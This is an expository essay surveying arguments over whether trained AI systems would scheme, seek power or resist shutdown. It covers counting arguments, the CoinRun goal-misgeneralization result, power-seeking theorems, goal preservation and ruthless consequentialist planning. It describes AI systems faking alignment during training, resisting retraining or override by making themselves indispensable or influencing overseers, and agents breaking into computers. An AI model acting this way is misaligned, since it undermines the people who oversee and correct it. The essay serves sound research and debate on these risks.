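Counting arguments rely on the indifference principle, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when there is no reason to think one more likely than another. The rule gives sensible answers for dice, which manufacturers make symmetrical, but unstable answers when nothing determines how to list the possibilities. Someone who knows nothing about a machine might list two possibilities, that its goal is benign or that it is harmful, and conclude that the chance of a benign goal is 50%. Someone else who knows just as little might list a benign goal, paperclips, postage stamps and world domination, and conclude that the chance is 25%.

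*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) makes the point with Bertrand's paradox. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle, a straight line joining two points on it, is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. Each method spreads probability evenly over something different, so the problem has no single answer until somebody specifies how the chord is chosen.

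One reader objected that almost any way of dividing the possibilities gives friendly goals a tiny share, unless it builds in very specific information. The essay's author replied that this objection is itself a counting argument, applied to ways of dividing the possibilities, and is open to the same criticism. The reader still has a point, because a 50% chance of friendliness looks no better grounded than a 50% chance that the machine will devote itself to some other pursuit. A machine cannot have a 50% chance of each of ten mutually exclusive pursuits, since the probabilities would add up to 500%.

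The author replied with an analogy from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would give it legs, and most would produce something like a blob of brain. Someone who only counted sequences would therefore expect intelligent animals to have no legs, but natural selection can easily favour legs. Nobody knows how hard it is to set up a training process that similarly favours sparing humans. The author still treats counting arguments as some evidence, but thinks they should carry less weight the further the count is from how developers train systems.

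### A worked case

The chance of a benign goal depends heavily on how the possible goals are weighted. Suppose that 1,000 goals fit the training data equally well and that 10 of them are benign. If all the goals are equally likely, the chance of a benign one is 1%.

Now suppose that training favours goals with short descriptions, so that each extra bit (binary digit) halves a goal's weight. Suppose also that each benign goal takes 20 bits to describe and each of the others takes 30. Each benign goal then has 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, times the weight of each non-benign goal. If each of the 990 non-benign goals has a weight of 1, the 10 benign goals have a total weight of 10,240, so the benign share is 10,240 out of 11,230, or about 91%.

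| Description lengths | Weight of the 10 benign goals | Weight of the other 990 | Benign share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored (equal weights) | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Benign 20 bits, others 30 | 10,240 | 990 | about 91% |
| Benign 30 bits, others 20 | 10 | 1,013,760 | about 0.001% |

These bit lengths are invented, and reversing them would leave benign goals with about one chance in 100,000. But a modest difference in description length is enough to outweigh a count of 99 to 1, since benign goals become more likely than not once their descriptions are seven bits shorter than the others.

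Benign goals could be either simpler or more complex than other goals. If a goal has to spell out everything people value, benign goals will be long. If pretraining has already given a model concepts such as honesty and helpfulness, a goal may need only a few bits to refer to them. Carlsmith also discusses the argument that schemers could have especially simple goals, and he complains that people who make it are often vague about what "simple" means. He examines a version from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write the algorithm down.

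### The overfitting parody

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered Carlsmith with a parody. A network overfits when it memorises its training examples and then fails on new ones. There are far more ways to overfit than to generalise, because a network that generalises has to behave in a fairly specific way on new examples, while one that overfits can do almost anything on them. By the logic of the strict argument, training should therefore nearly always produce a network that overfits.

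They illustrate this with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10<sup>430,100,828</sup> ways to assign an answer to every pair. The researchers trained the network on only 992 problems. Of the assignments that get those 992 right, the share that also get at least half of the test problems right was too small for standard high-precision software to compute. The network still learned to add numbers it had not seen.

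Belrose and Pope use an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that networks can represent the bad solutions, which a defender might doubt. Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks were almost perfect on their training data but no better than chance on new data. Their parameters were often close to those of the good networks that ordinary training produces, so SGD avoids bad solutions even though they are nearby.

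Belrose and Pope concluded that the indifference principle is invalid and that both the strict and hazy arguments fail. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. The parody does not support a number that low, because refuting an argument for scheming only removes a reason to expect it. Being 99.9% confident that scheming will not emerge requires separate evidence, which they draw from the known tendencies of neural networks.

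### What should one count?

In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Hubinger agreed that the overfitting argument fails but disagreed about why. A mathematical function is a complete list of inputs and their outputs, and many different programs can compute the same function. He argued that one should count programs rather than functions, and that doing so correctly predicts that networks will generalise.

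Counting the possible programs that fill one megabyte, or 8 million bits, shows why. A program that memorises the training data in a large table might use half of that space, leaving 4 million bits free to take any value, so there are about 2<sup>4,000,000</sup> such programs. A program that contains a short rule for addition leaves nearly all of the space free for comments and other useless material, so there are nearly 2<sup>8,000,000</sup> of those. Correct addition is only one function, but vastly more programs compute it than compute any particular memorised table with arbitrary answers elsewhere. The halving rule in the worked case follows from the same counting. If every bit is equally likely to be a 0 or a 1, a program that needs 20 particular bits turns up with probability 2<sup>−20</sup>, and each further bit it needs halves that probability.

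Hubinger's reply shows that counting can work as a method, but not that it favours schemers. Critics in the discussion pointed out that his calculation describes an idealised computer reading random code, which has little in common with SGD adjusting a network. For the argument to apply to SGD, someone would have to show that more parameter settings produce schemers than non-schemers, a factual claim that could be false. Hubinger said he would gladly count parameter settings, but that nobody understands them well enough to do so effectively. He also said he had no airtight proof that deception was likely.

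Carlsmith defended the hazy argument by returning to Bob. If Bob spent an afternoon playing golf in a city with ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, then counting venues was a bad way to predict his afternoon, but we learn little from this about whether he prefers Chinese or Mexican food. Similarly, the fact that SGD avoids overfitting bears on scheming only if schemers share the property that makes SGD avoid overfitted networks. It is not obvious that they do, since a schemer pursues the same goal during training and after it.

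Carlsmith also asked what should replace the indifference principle. If one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer and there are no clues, it seems reasonable to give each resident a roughly one in 1,000 chance of being the murderer. A critic who rejects all such reasoning needs to explain why it is sensible here but not in the hazy counting argument. He agreed, however, that good evidence about what SGD favours could quickly outweigh any counting argument, and he welcomed attempts to find it.

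Belrose and Pope also object that goals may be the wrong things to count. Counting them suggests a machine that stores its goal in one part and uses a separate part to pursue whatever goal is stored. They expect networks to learn many habits that different situations trigger, and a "goal" to be an observer's summary of the resulting behaviour. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for many surgical plans and chooses the one that a second program rates least likely to end in a malpractice suit. Searching through more plans would turn up ones that fool the rating program, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, but it would not make the system plot against lawyers.

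The example shows that a system can contain an objective without pursuing it the way a person would. Carlsmith answered that explicit goals explain some human behaviour, such as his buying a plane ticket because he wants to go to New York. If AI systems come to plan in the same way, they will have goals in the sense that scheming requires. He accepts that scheming is a much stranger hypothesis for systems that have goals only in a looser sense.

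### CoinRun and the goals that data leave open

In an experiment from the early 2020s, a system learned the wrong goal. Lauro Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent aiming for the coin would have earned the same score as one aiming to go right. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully but headed for the right-hand end instead of the coin.

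Pessimists take this as confirmation that a perfect training score can hide an unintended goal. The website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says an AI might not aim at what its developers trained it for because "there are many ways to perform well in training". A reviewer of Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that, in the same experiment, putting the coin in random places in only a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem. The agent learned to go for the coin even though astronomically many bizarre rules would also have fitted that mixed set of episodes.

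The two results are consistent with each other. Training produced a simple rule rather than a random one from all those that fit the data, and when two simple rules fit, it produced the one the designers did not want. The list of goals worth worrying about is therefore much shorter than the list of all possible goals. But the repair worked because the researchers knew which alternative to rule out, and developers of a more capable system may not know.

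In a reply to the reviewer, Byrnes argued against extending the reassuring half of the result to superintelligence, because CoinRun agents are far too simple to scheme. A system that understands it is in training and wants to protect its goal will give the right answers whatever that goal is. Every goal therefore fits the data, and adding more varied examples does not show which one the system has. The reviewer found this persuasive enough to lower an earlier, favourable rating of Belrose and Pope's essay.

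### What training is known to favour

By 2026 researchers know a good deal about which solutions training favours, but little about how this applies to scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs change slightly. Wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones, although they can represent many more bad solutions. There is some evidence that a function's share of the possible parameter settings roughly predicts how likely SGD is to find it, which supports Hubinger's view that counting functions was the mistake. Language-model assistants can follow instructions unlike any in their training, even in other languages when their instruction training was in English.

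Belrose and Pope think these tendencies count against scheming. A schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could get away with something, whereas a network's behaviour tends to change gradually. They also argue that deep networks act like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with the long chains of reasoning that scheming seems to need. This argument is now much weaker, because current models can write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

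Scheming takes extra computation, because the system has to keep track of both the truth and the false account it is giving. If training favours fast solutions, this puts schemers at a disadvantage, which Carlsmith thinks outweighs any advantage they get from having simpler goals. One participant in the discussion of the essay argued that as networks grow, the preference for speed becomes relatively weaker and the preference for short descriptions becomes stronger. Nobody has measured either effect for scheming well enough to settle which is larger.

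Byrnes also cautions that the result of a count depends on what is taken as given. Counting correctly suggests that a random network cannot plan far ahead or deceive anyone. But a forecast about superintelligence already assumes that training has produced a capable planner, so the rarity of such planners is no longer evidence against scheming. He accepts that counting arguments provide negligible evidence of disaster if there are other reasons to rule out schemers that understand their situation.

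Even people who find counting persuasive can base most of their forecast on the facts about training. In the discussion of *Counting arguments in AI safety*, the reader who had defended counting gave a random superintelligent network one chance in 10<sup>9999</sup> of being friendly, but raised that to about 20% for a system built on a pretrained model and perhaps 50% after post-training. The reader offered these numbers only as an illustration, as the first that came to mind, and said that almost all the work was in figuring out how the details of training should change the starting estimate.

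## Instrumental convergence: when different goals recommend the same steps

Pessimists argue that a superintelligence with a strange goal could be dangerous even if the goal itself, such as calculating the digits of π, doesn't involve harming anyone. Their argument relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that a wide range of final goals would give an agent reason to take some of the same steps, such as staying in operation and gathering resources. They add that people could get in the way of those steps.

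A forum wiki entry, *Instrumental convergence*, illustrates the idea with a huge machine strung with superconducting cables. Anyone who found it could tell, without knowing what it did, that technologically advanced aliens had built it, because such cables would be useful for many different purposes.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

Stephen Omohundro made an early case for convergence in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using the example of a robot built to play chess. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, quotes his warning that without special precautions the robot would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety. The robot would have reason to do these things even though nobody had programmed it to, because it can't win games while switched off and extra computing power would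 help it find better moves.

Omohundro expected goal-driven systems to improve themselves, behave rationally, preserve their utility functions, prevent counterfeit utility, protect themselves, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. A chess robot would produce counterfeit utility if it altered its record of wins instead of winning games.

Bostrom gave the thesis its standard form in 2012. He wrote that some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples were self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. In his 2014 book, he applied the thesis to the π calculator, arguing that the machine would often have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to eliminate potential threats.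 Humans might be threats, he argued, and are certainly made of matter the machine could use. Gallow, a philosopher who doubts the thesis, recounts this argument in *Instrumental Divergence* and adds that Bostrom hedged most of these claims and marked them as speculative.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued to the point of catastrophe

Bostrom moves from what would be useful to agents to what they will do. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that many agents would pursue it. He argues that a forecast of catastrophe needs a much stronger claim than either, that many agents would seek so much power that getting it would permanently disempower humanity.

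Thorstad uses bank robbery to show that an agent may not pursue something even when it would help achieve the agent's goals. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people want to be paid for their work, but far fewer would seize a fortune if it greatly harmed others. Very few want to rule the world, partly because most people find the prospect unappealing.

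An agent without scruples might also choose not to seek power. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he won't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he would probably fail. Seeking power first would also set back some goals. A machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to develop advanced technology first, because that would delay the delivery.

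Defenders of the thesis reply that acquiring resources and technology would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence than for people. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small is making an assumption about the agent's desires. This answer is only partly convincing. Whether an agent minds spending a week on a project depends on its desires, but a more capable agent will generally need less time and fail less often, whatever it wants.

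Under the social baseline, an advanced AI, like Thorstad, has scruples that compete with its wish for power. The optimiser baseline allows for an agent with a single goal and no competing values, which would be much more likely to pursue power because it is useful. Thorstad's example therefore shows that convergence does not follow from intelligence alone, but not that an AI would have anything like his reasons for staying out of the bank.

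Pessimists often try to close the gap by arguing that developers will deploy misaligned systems, whose goals are not ones people would want them to have. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To cause a catastrophe, an agent would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else so strongly that the amount it could achieve outweighed the loss. Suppose an agent counts each paperclip as one point and the disempowerment of humanity as minus a trillion. It would strongly object to disempowering people, but would still do it for two trillion extra paperclips.

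Training mistakes do happen, as when researchers rewarded a simulated agent for minimising the number of tomatoes that looked unwatered and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad accepts such examples but thinks they involve very simple systems and much less misalignment than a catastrophe would require. His main evidence that more capable systems will do better is that language models understand what people mean by their instructions. As the debate over orthogonality showed, this is evidence more about what models understand than about what motivates them.

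### A theorem about keeping options open

Informal arguments left many philosophers unpersuaded, so several researchers have tried to prove that power-seeking is common. The best-known result is from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Thorstad restates this result in a simplified form.

The model is a Markov decision process, a standard way of describing choices over time. The world has a finite number of states. At each step the agent takes an action, moves to another state or stays where it is, and receives that state's reward. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. When γ is close to 1, the reduction per step is small and the agent is very patient. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible total of discounted rewards.

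Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as an agent's average ability to do well from there on, across the reward functions it might have. For a state *s* the definition is

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the expected value of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and *V*\*(*s*) is the total reward the best policy would earn starting from *s*. Power concerns the future, so the formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the current state. The fraction at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

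The theorem also depends on a special meaning of "most reward functions". Reshuffling a reward function means assigning the same rewards to different states. "Most reward functions favour A over B" means that, for any starting reward function, at least as many reshufflings favour A as favour B. This counts ways to rearrange rewards, without considering which reward functions developers use or what trained systems want.

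Suppose one action leads to region A and another to region B, and the agent has no other way into either. If A contains a copy of B, with only the states' names changed, then entering A is optimal for most reward functions. In one of the paper's examples, a small virtual world, an agent can enter a room on the left or right, or shut down permanently. From either room it can go on to other states, but after shutdown it can only stay shut down. The states reachable through either room therefore include a relabelled copy of those reachable through shutdown, as well as others, so entering a room is optimal for most reward functions.

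### A worked case

Suppose an agent can either shut down or go to a junction that leads to any of three other end states, where it will remain. Only the four end states carry rewards, which are all different and drawn at random in the same way. Each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the agent prefers shutdown with probability 25%.

The definition of power gives a matching result. If each reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 0.5, the average of a single reward. At the junction, the agent can choose the best of three rewards, which averages 0.75.

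Now suppose developers train 80% of agents to prefer shutdown when asked, and the other 20% have goals drawn as before. The share of agents that prefer shutdown is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 85%. The distribution of goals has changed since the first calculation, but the states and available moves are the same.

| Goals of the agents | Other end states | Share preferring shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| All drawn alike | 3 | 25% |
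| All drawn alike | 99 | 1% |
| 80% trained to prefer shutdown, the rest drawn alike | 3 | 85% |
| 80% trained to prefer shutdown, the rest drawn alike | 99 | 80.2% |
| 80% trained to want one of the other end states, the rest drawn alike | 3 | 5% |

Adding more end states makes a willingness to shut down very rare when all the goals are drawn in the same way, but it hardly matters when training has made most agents willing. The last row shows that training can also make agents less willing to shut down, if developers reward them for tasks that only a running system can finish.

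The 80% figure is invented. The two camps disagree about what the real figure would be, and examining the states and moves cannot settle the disagreement. Someone who holds the social baseline expects training on human text and human feedback to make most systems accept correction. A defender of the optimiser baseline doubts that such training would affect a system's final goals, or that its effects would last as the system became more capable.

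A pessimist could still reasonably worry even if a high percentage of agents would accept shutdown. If ten developers each built one agent, and each agent independently had an 85% chance of accepting shutdown, there would be about an 80% chance that at least one preferred to keep running. Assuming independence is a simplification, because real systems may share training methods and faults.

### Dreamland and reshuffled values

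Thorstad first objects that the theorem is about agents avoiding shutdown, while the argument for catastrophe depends on agents trying to take control. Avoiding shutdown matters most once an agent already has a dangerous plan, because people might otherwise stop it by turning it off. Turner and colleagues conjectured that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they did not argue for this at length. They define an agent as having power if it is well placed to achieve its goals, which could include benefiting humanity or saving the whales.

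His next objection replaces the shutdown state with a place he calls Dreamland. An agent that enters Dreamland can never leave, but it can move freely among the many states there, each a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the two rooms offer. The theorem then implies that entering Dreamland is optimal for most reward functions.

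In the worked case, replacing the shutdown state with nine Dreamland states would leave twelve end states, and the best of the twelve would be in Dreamland 75% of the time. An agent in Dreamland would be as harmless as one that had been switched off, but 75% of agents would be willing to go there, compared with the 25% willing to be shut down.

Thorstad offers defenders two responses. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case developers could solve the problem by building a Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are very similar and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second response, but accepting it means giving up the method that produced the original result, because counting states no longer predicts what the agent will do.

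A defender could reply that the states of the outside world differ in ways that agents are likely to care about, since developers train systems to act in that world. This is a sensible reason to expect that few agents would choose Dreamland, but it relies on a claim about what training makes agents want, not on the theorem. Bertrand's paradox creates a similar difficulty for the indifference principle, because in both cases the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities.

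Thorstad's most developed objection concerns reshuffling an agent's values. If an agent in the virtual world values shutdown at 3, two states in the left-hand room at 2 each, two in the right-hand room at 1 each, and everything else at 0, it will choose to shut down. If its values for shutdown and one of the right-hand states were swapped, it would go right instead. But the agent acts on the values it actually has, so the number of rearrangements that favour staying on is little evidence of what it will do.

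The count would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with the rearranged values. Thorstad doubts this for agents that can learn values. He considers helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but a slightly different upbringing would not plausibly have swapped them. Adding blackmail and murder to his options multiplies the number of rearrangements that would make him a criminal without making him more likely to be one.

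This is a good reason not to treat the count as a probability. Thorstad goes further and says a superintelligence would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting itself down was better than disempowering humanity. A pessimist can accept that the machine would reach this conclusion but deny that it would care. The old lady is safe with Thorstad because his upbringing taught him to care about her as well as to know right from wrong, and pessimists doubt that AI training does the same.

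Another reply is to count only the goals that training could have produced. Clark describes a 2023 paper in which Krakovna and Kramár argue formally that an agent with one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown when it meets a new situation. This is closer to how developers build systems, but Clark points out that the argument is mathematical, not experimental, and assumes the agent has learned some goal consistent with its training. Training can strongly favour some of these goals over others, as the CoinRun experiment showed.

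### Desires drawn at random

Gallow asks how much of Bostrom's list would survive if pessimists were right that a superintelligence's desires are effectively random. He calls the agent Sia and assigns a number to each complete way the world might turn out, with higher numbers for worlds that satisfy her desires better. To count as random, her desires must meet three conditions: no world is expected to satisfy her better than any other, high and low values are equally likely around that shared expectation, and knowing how much she likes one world doesn't help predict how much she likes another. His earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, gives the details.

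Under these conditions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two acts in any single decision, however one describes the acts. If her only options are to continue a calculation or to stop and seize the world's resources, she has a 50% chance of preferring each. She cares about whole worlds, and worlds where she interrupted her work differ from worlds where she didn't, so she may simply dislike the interruption.

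With three or more options, Sia becomes somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The expected value of an act with many possible results averages how much she values each one, so it tends to be middling. An act with one certain result can have a very high or very low value for her, so it is more often the best option and also more often the worst. Gallow measures an act's certainty as the square root of the sum of its results' squared probabilities, so one sure result scores 1 and four equally likely results score 0.5. In his illustration with three acts, Sia has a 38% chance of choosing the most predictable one, 33% for the next and 29% for the least predictable. This result depends on the slightly stronger assumption that her values for all worlds come from the same bell-shaped distribution.

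A preference for certainty doesn't clearly favour survival or self-improvement. Sia cannot foresee what she would choose after improving her own mind, so improvement may leave more to chance. If she is a disruptive newcomer, the future may also be more predictable without her.

Gallow finds a bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia can either change her desires, after which she will certainly choose prize B, or keep them and choose between prizes A and B. The three possible outcomes are that she changes her desires and gets B, keeps them and gets A, or keeps them and gets B. If the values she assigns to these outcomes are drawn at random in the same way, each outcome is equally likely to be her favourite. Two of the three require her to keep her desires, so she keeps them with a probability of two-thirds.

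He also finds a bias towards options that lead to more choices. Suppose Sia is offered a series of 100 prizes, one a day, and each day she can take the prize and end the game or wait for the next one. Suppose also that she can commit to a plan in advance. Only one of the 100 plans takes the first prize, so if her values for the prizes are all drawn at random in the same way, she has about a 99% chance of waiting on the first day. This resembles the result of Turner and colleagues, but having more choices later is not the same as having power over people.

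Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. He finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources. When he does find a bias, it often means only that one of several options is more likely than it would be if all were equally likely, which is a much weaker claim than that the option is more likely than not.

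It is hard to accept, for real goals, the condition that Sia's feelings about one world can't be predicted from her feelings about another. Someone who likes a world with a billion paperclips will probably like a very similar world with a billion and one. The desires Gallow samples have no such pattern, and few of them resemble anything a developer would train a system to want. His results therefore work best against pessimists who appeal to goals picked at random from all possible goals. Answering a pessimist who thinks training will produce a patterned but unwelcome goal, such as a desire for ever more of some physical thing, requires a different argument.

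Clark replies that there is no need to average over goals. If a goal takes time to achieve, shutting the agent down early makes success less likely, whatever the goal is. People who can override the agent therefore lower its chances of success, provided it regards its goal as settled and sees no benefit in their corrections. This gives the agent an incentive to make an override less likely, which it could do without harming anyone, for example by making itself indispensable or influencing the few people in charge.

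Clark concedes that the argument gives the direction of the incentive but not its strength, so it does not predict what an agent will do. The argument also doesn't cover some designs. An agent that is uncertain about its goal may want people to remain able to override it, because their intervention would give it information about that goal. Researchers have also proposed agents with deliberately incomplete preferences. For some pairs of outcomes, these agents neither prefer one nor regard the two as equally good, which violates Clark's assumption that a single score represents everything an agent wants.

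### Agents close to absolute power

The philosopher Christian Tarsney thinks Gallow and Thorstad have shown that convergence lacks support, but not that it is false. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, he tries to state what is true in the idea of convergence, using fewer assumptions than the earlier theorems. Turner and colleagues assumed an agent that adds up discounted rewards over time. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assumed a world divided into regions, with specific rules for how resources grow. Tarsney uses decision trees, which branch at each choice and each chance event and end in a final outcome. He assumes only that the agent maximises expected utility, and he allows any ranking of final outcomes.

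Tarsney also imagines a randomly generated set of goals, to represent ignorance about what the agent wants. This approach favours no outcome in advance and rules out no assignment of utilities. He then defines several versions of power and proves that each is, to some degree, a convergent instrumental goal.

Suppose one option would let an agent bring about everything a second option would, and more. An agent that cares only about final outcomes can do at least as well with the first option, whatever it wants. Gallow's Sia might still refuse the first option, because she can also care about how an outcome is reached. Gallow and Tarsney therefore disagree partly because they make different assumptions about what an agent can value.

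Tarsney also proves a result that limits how useful this is for prediction. In many situations, no version of power that could serve as a convergent goal ranks an agent's options. For example, an agent might be able to take over either a shipping company or a genetics laboratory. Each would let it do things the other would not, so which gives it more power depends on what it wants to do.

The ranking problem shrinks as an option comes closer to giving an agent absolute power. An option that let the agent bring about any outcome would include everything the other options offered, so we could tell that it was at least as good without knowing the agent's goal. Tarsney therefore concludes that convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

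The modest behaviour of present systems, which have few opportunities to gain power, may therefore be little guide to what far more capable successors would do with many. But Tarsney's result concerns agents that maximise expected utility over outcomes, and he is sceptical of the argument that any sufficiently optimised agent must become one. The simple case does not cover an agent that also objects to the act of taking control. Tarsney says he aims to partially vindicate one premise of the argument for catastrophe, and he is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves.

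### Would a rational agent protect its goals?

Goal preservation stands out on Bostrom's list because it would make mistakes hard to correct. A misaligned system with reason to keep its goals has reason to resist retraining. But Southan, Ward and Semler deny in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals.

Gallow's finding that Sia tends to keep her desires is compatible with this, because the two results concern different questions. Sia looks ahead and uses her present desires to judge a future in which they have changed, whereas the timing problem is about whether an agent that does change its goal has broken a rule of rationality.

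Highly capable systems could differ in whether they resist retraining. A system that judges the consequences of retraining by its present goal will usually resist, like Häggström's paperclip maximiser. One that only looks for ways to complete its current task might never consider those consequences.

### Does the danger lie in the plans?

Some pessimists argue that an AI's motives hardly matter because the danger comes from the task. Rob Bensinger wrote in 2023 that if one randomly picked a plan that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious feat, such as inventing fast-running software emulations of human brains, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. He assumed shorter plans were more likely to be picked. On this view, effective plans for hard tasks tend to involve gaining resources and removing obstacles, including people.

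Alexander Turner, whose theorem pessimists often cite, argues that convergence always depends on what an AI is like. In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (2026), he uses "psychology" for anything that affects how an AI computes its next action, including its goals, rules of thumb and search methods. He separates two claims that pessimists tend to merge. Bostrom defined instrumental convergence as a claim about most goals, while Bensinger's claim, which Turner calls success-conditioned convergence, is about most successful plans for a given goal.

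Turner argues that both claims need assumptions about psychology. Reality determines which plans would work. For example, a one-way door can prevent someone from reaching both a room of apples and a room of bananas in the time available. But something still has to choose among the plans that would work, and an AI that dislikes lying will choose a different plan from one that hates people. Bensinger already assumes a way of choosing when he picks plans at random and favours short ones.

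He uses the idea of an alignment tax to describe the role of reality. The tax is the loss in the chance of success that comes from insisting on a safe plan. If the most effective plan for curing a disease has a 90% chance of working but would endanger millions of people, and the best safe plan has a 60% chance, the tax is 30 percentage points. Facts about biology and engineering determine how high it is, but whether an AI would accept it depends on the AI. The danger lies in the task itself if the task has no safe solution, as with torturing everyone forever, and comes entirely from how the AI chooses if safe plans are as good as dangerous ones.

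In the best reply to Turner's essay, a commenter suggested that the abundance of deadly plans might be a good first explanation of why real attempts go wrong, even if a suitable AI could in principle avoid them. The commenter compared plans to particles of gas. If someone closes a sliding door between two equal containers of gas, the left one will almost certainly not hold more than 55% of the particles, because only a tiny share of the possible arrangements are that uneven. In principle, a device could track the particles and move the door quickly enough to trap more on one side, but nobody would mention that when explaining why an ordinary person closing the door fails to do it.

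Turner answered that even if most such programs would kill people, it would still be wrong to blame the set of programs rather than how people choose among them. The commenter accepted that the comparison might fail and claimed only that the discussion had not settled the question. One reason to doubt the comparison is that counting arrangements works so well for gas particles because constant collisions mix them thoroughly, and no one has identified a similar process for an AI's plans. Developers also try to train systems not to choose plans that harm people.

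Pessimists have a better argument if they stop claiming that an AI's psychology is irrelevant. Turner regards one version as a valid conjecture about what training does, namely that optimising an AI hard for success might by default produce a way of choosing plans that favours dangerous ones, largely because there are so many dangerous plans. One might also argue that companies will prefer systems that maximise success because such systems earn more, but Turner points out that this argument is also about how an AI trades safety against success.

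### Is the concept too vague to use?

In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) proposes abandoning the concept. Arepo argues that people have used the term so loosely that it may never have made a meaningful prediction, and suspects that nobody can repair the definition. Arepo thinks that even on the most favourable reading, the concept has predicted AI behaviour much worse than a good general model should. The essay also counts it among sweeping predictions that people made before they had evidence, which have seldom succeeded. Arepo claims no expertise, estimates having recently spent 200 to 300 hours on technical AI safety, and calls the essay a work in progress.

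Turner and colleagues, Gallow and Tarsney each defined a version of convergence precisely enough to prove something about it, so calling the idea "incoherent" is too strong. But their versions differ, and they disagree about what a random goal is. Turner and colleagues found that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, whereas Gallow found no general bias towards survival. These differences support Arepo's complaint about loose usage, and anyone who says that convergence "has been proved" should say which version they mean.

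Arepo also criticises writers who apply the concept to the Hugging Face attack. Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that 700 AI agents worked together in that attack. Agents that gain access to other people's computers behave as Omohundro said his chess robot would. The resemblance is weak evidence for his explanation, because an agent can seek access without having worked out that access would serve its final goal.

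Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, describes how reinforcement learning, or the character that a language model adopts, could give a system a tendency to seek power for its own sake. Such a system might be excellent at hacking but poor at judging whether a particular step helps a larger plan. It could then take dangerous actions in a bid for power that had no plausible chance of succeeding. Taylor argues that this risk would arrive earlier than the risk from rational power-seekers, which would wait until they had some prospect of success.

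## Consequentialism: the argument that great capability brings ruthlessness

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes defends the optimiser baseline by asking how any machine could do what a superintelligence would be able to do, rather than by counting possible minds, goals or plans. His answer leads him to expect a "ruthless sociopath", a system that lies, cheats and steals whenever it gains by doing so and does not care whether anyone lives or dies.

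### The argument step by step

An AI that picked its actions at random would almost never found an innovative company and run it for years without help, or invent a new field of science. If an AI does either, something must explain how it finds the right actions. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice.

In this debate, a consequentialist agent is a system that chooses actions by searching for ones that will achieve its goals, not one that follows the ethical theory of consequentialism. A simple example is a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and picks the one most likely to lead to a win. Byrnes also counts reinforcement learning as consequentialist, because it finds high-scoring actions by trial and error.

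The other explanation is imitation. Developers can train a system to predict what a skilled person would do in many situations, and then have it do what it predicts. Byrnes believes language models get almost all their ability this way.

An AI that imitates people picks up ordinary human restraint, because most of the people it copies are not ruthless. A search algorithm lacks that source of restraint and is built to find the plan that scores highest, so it rejects an appalling plan only if another plan scores higher.

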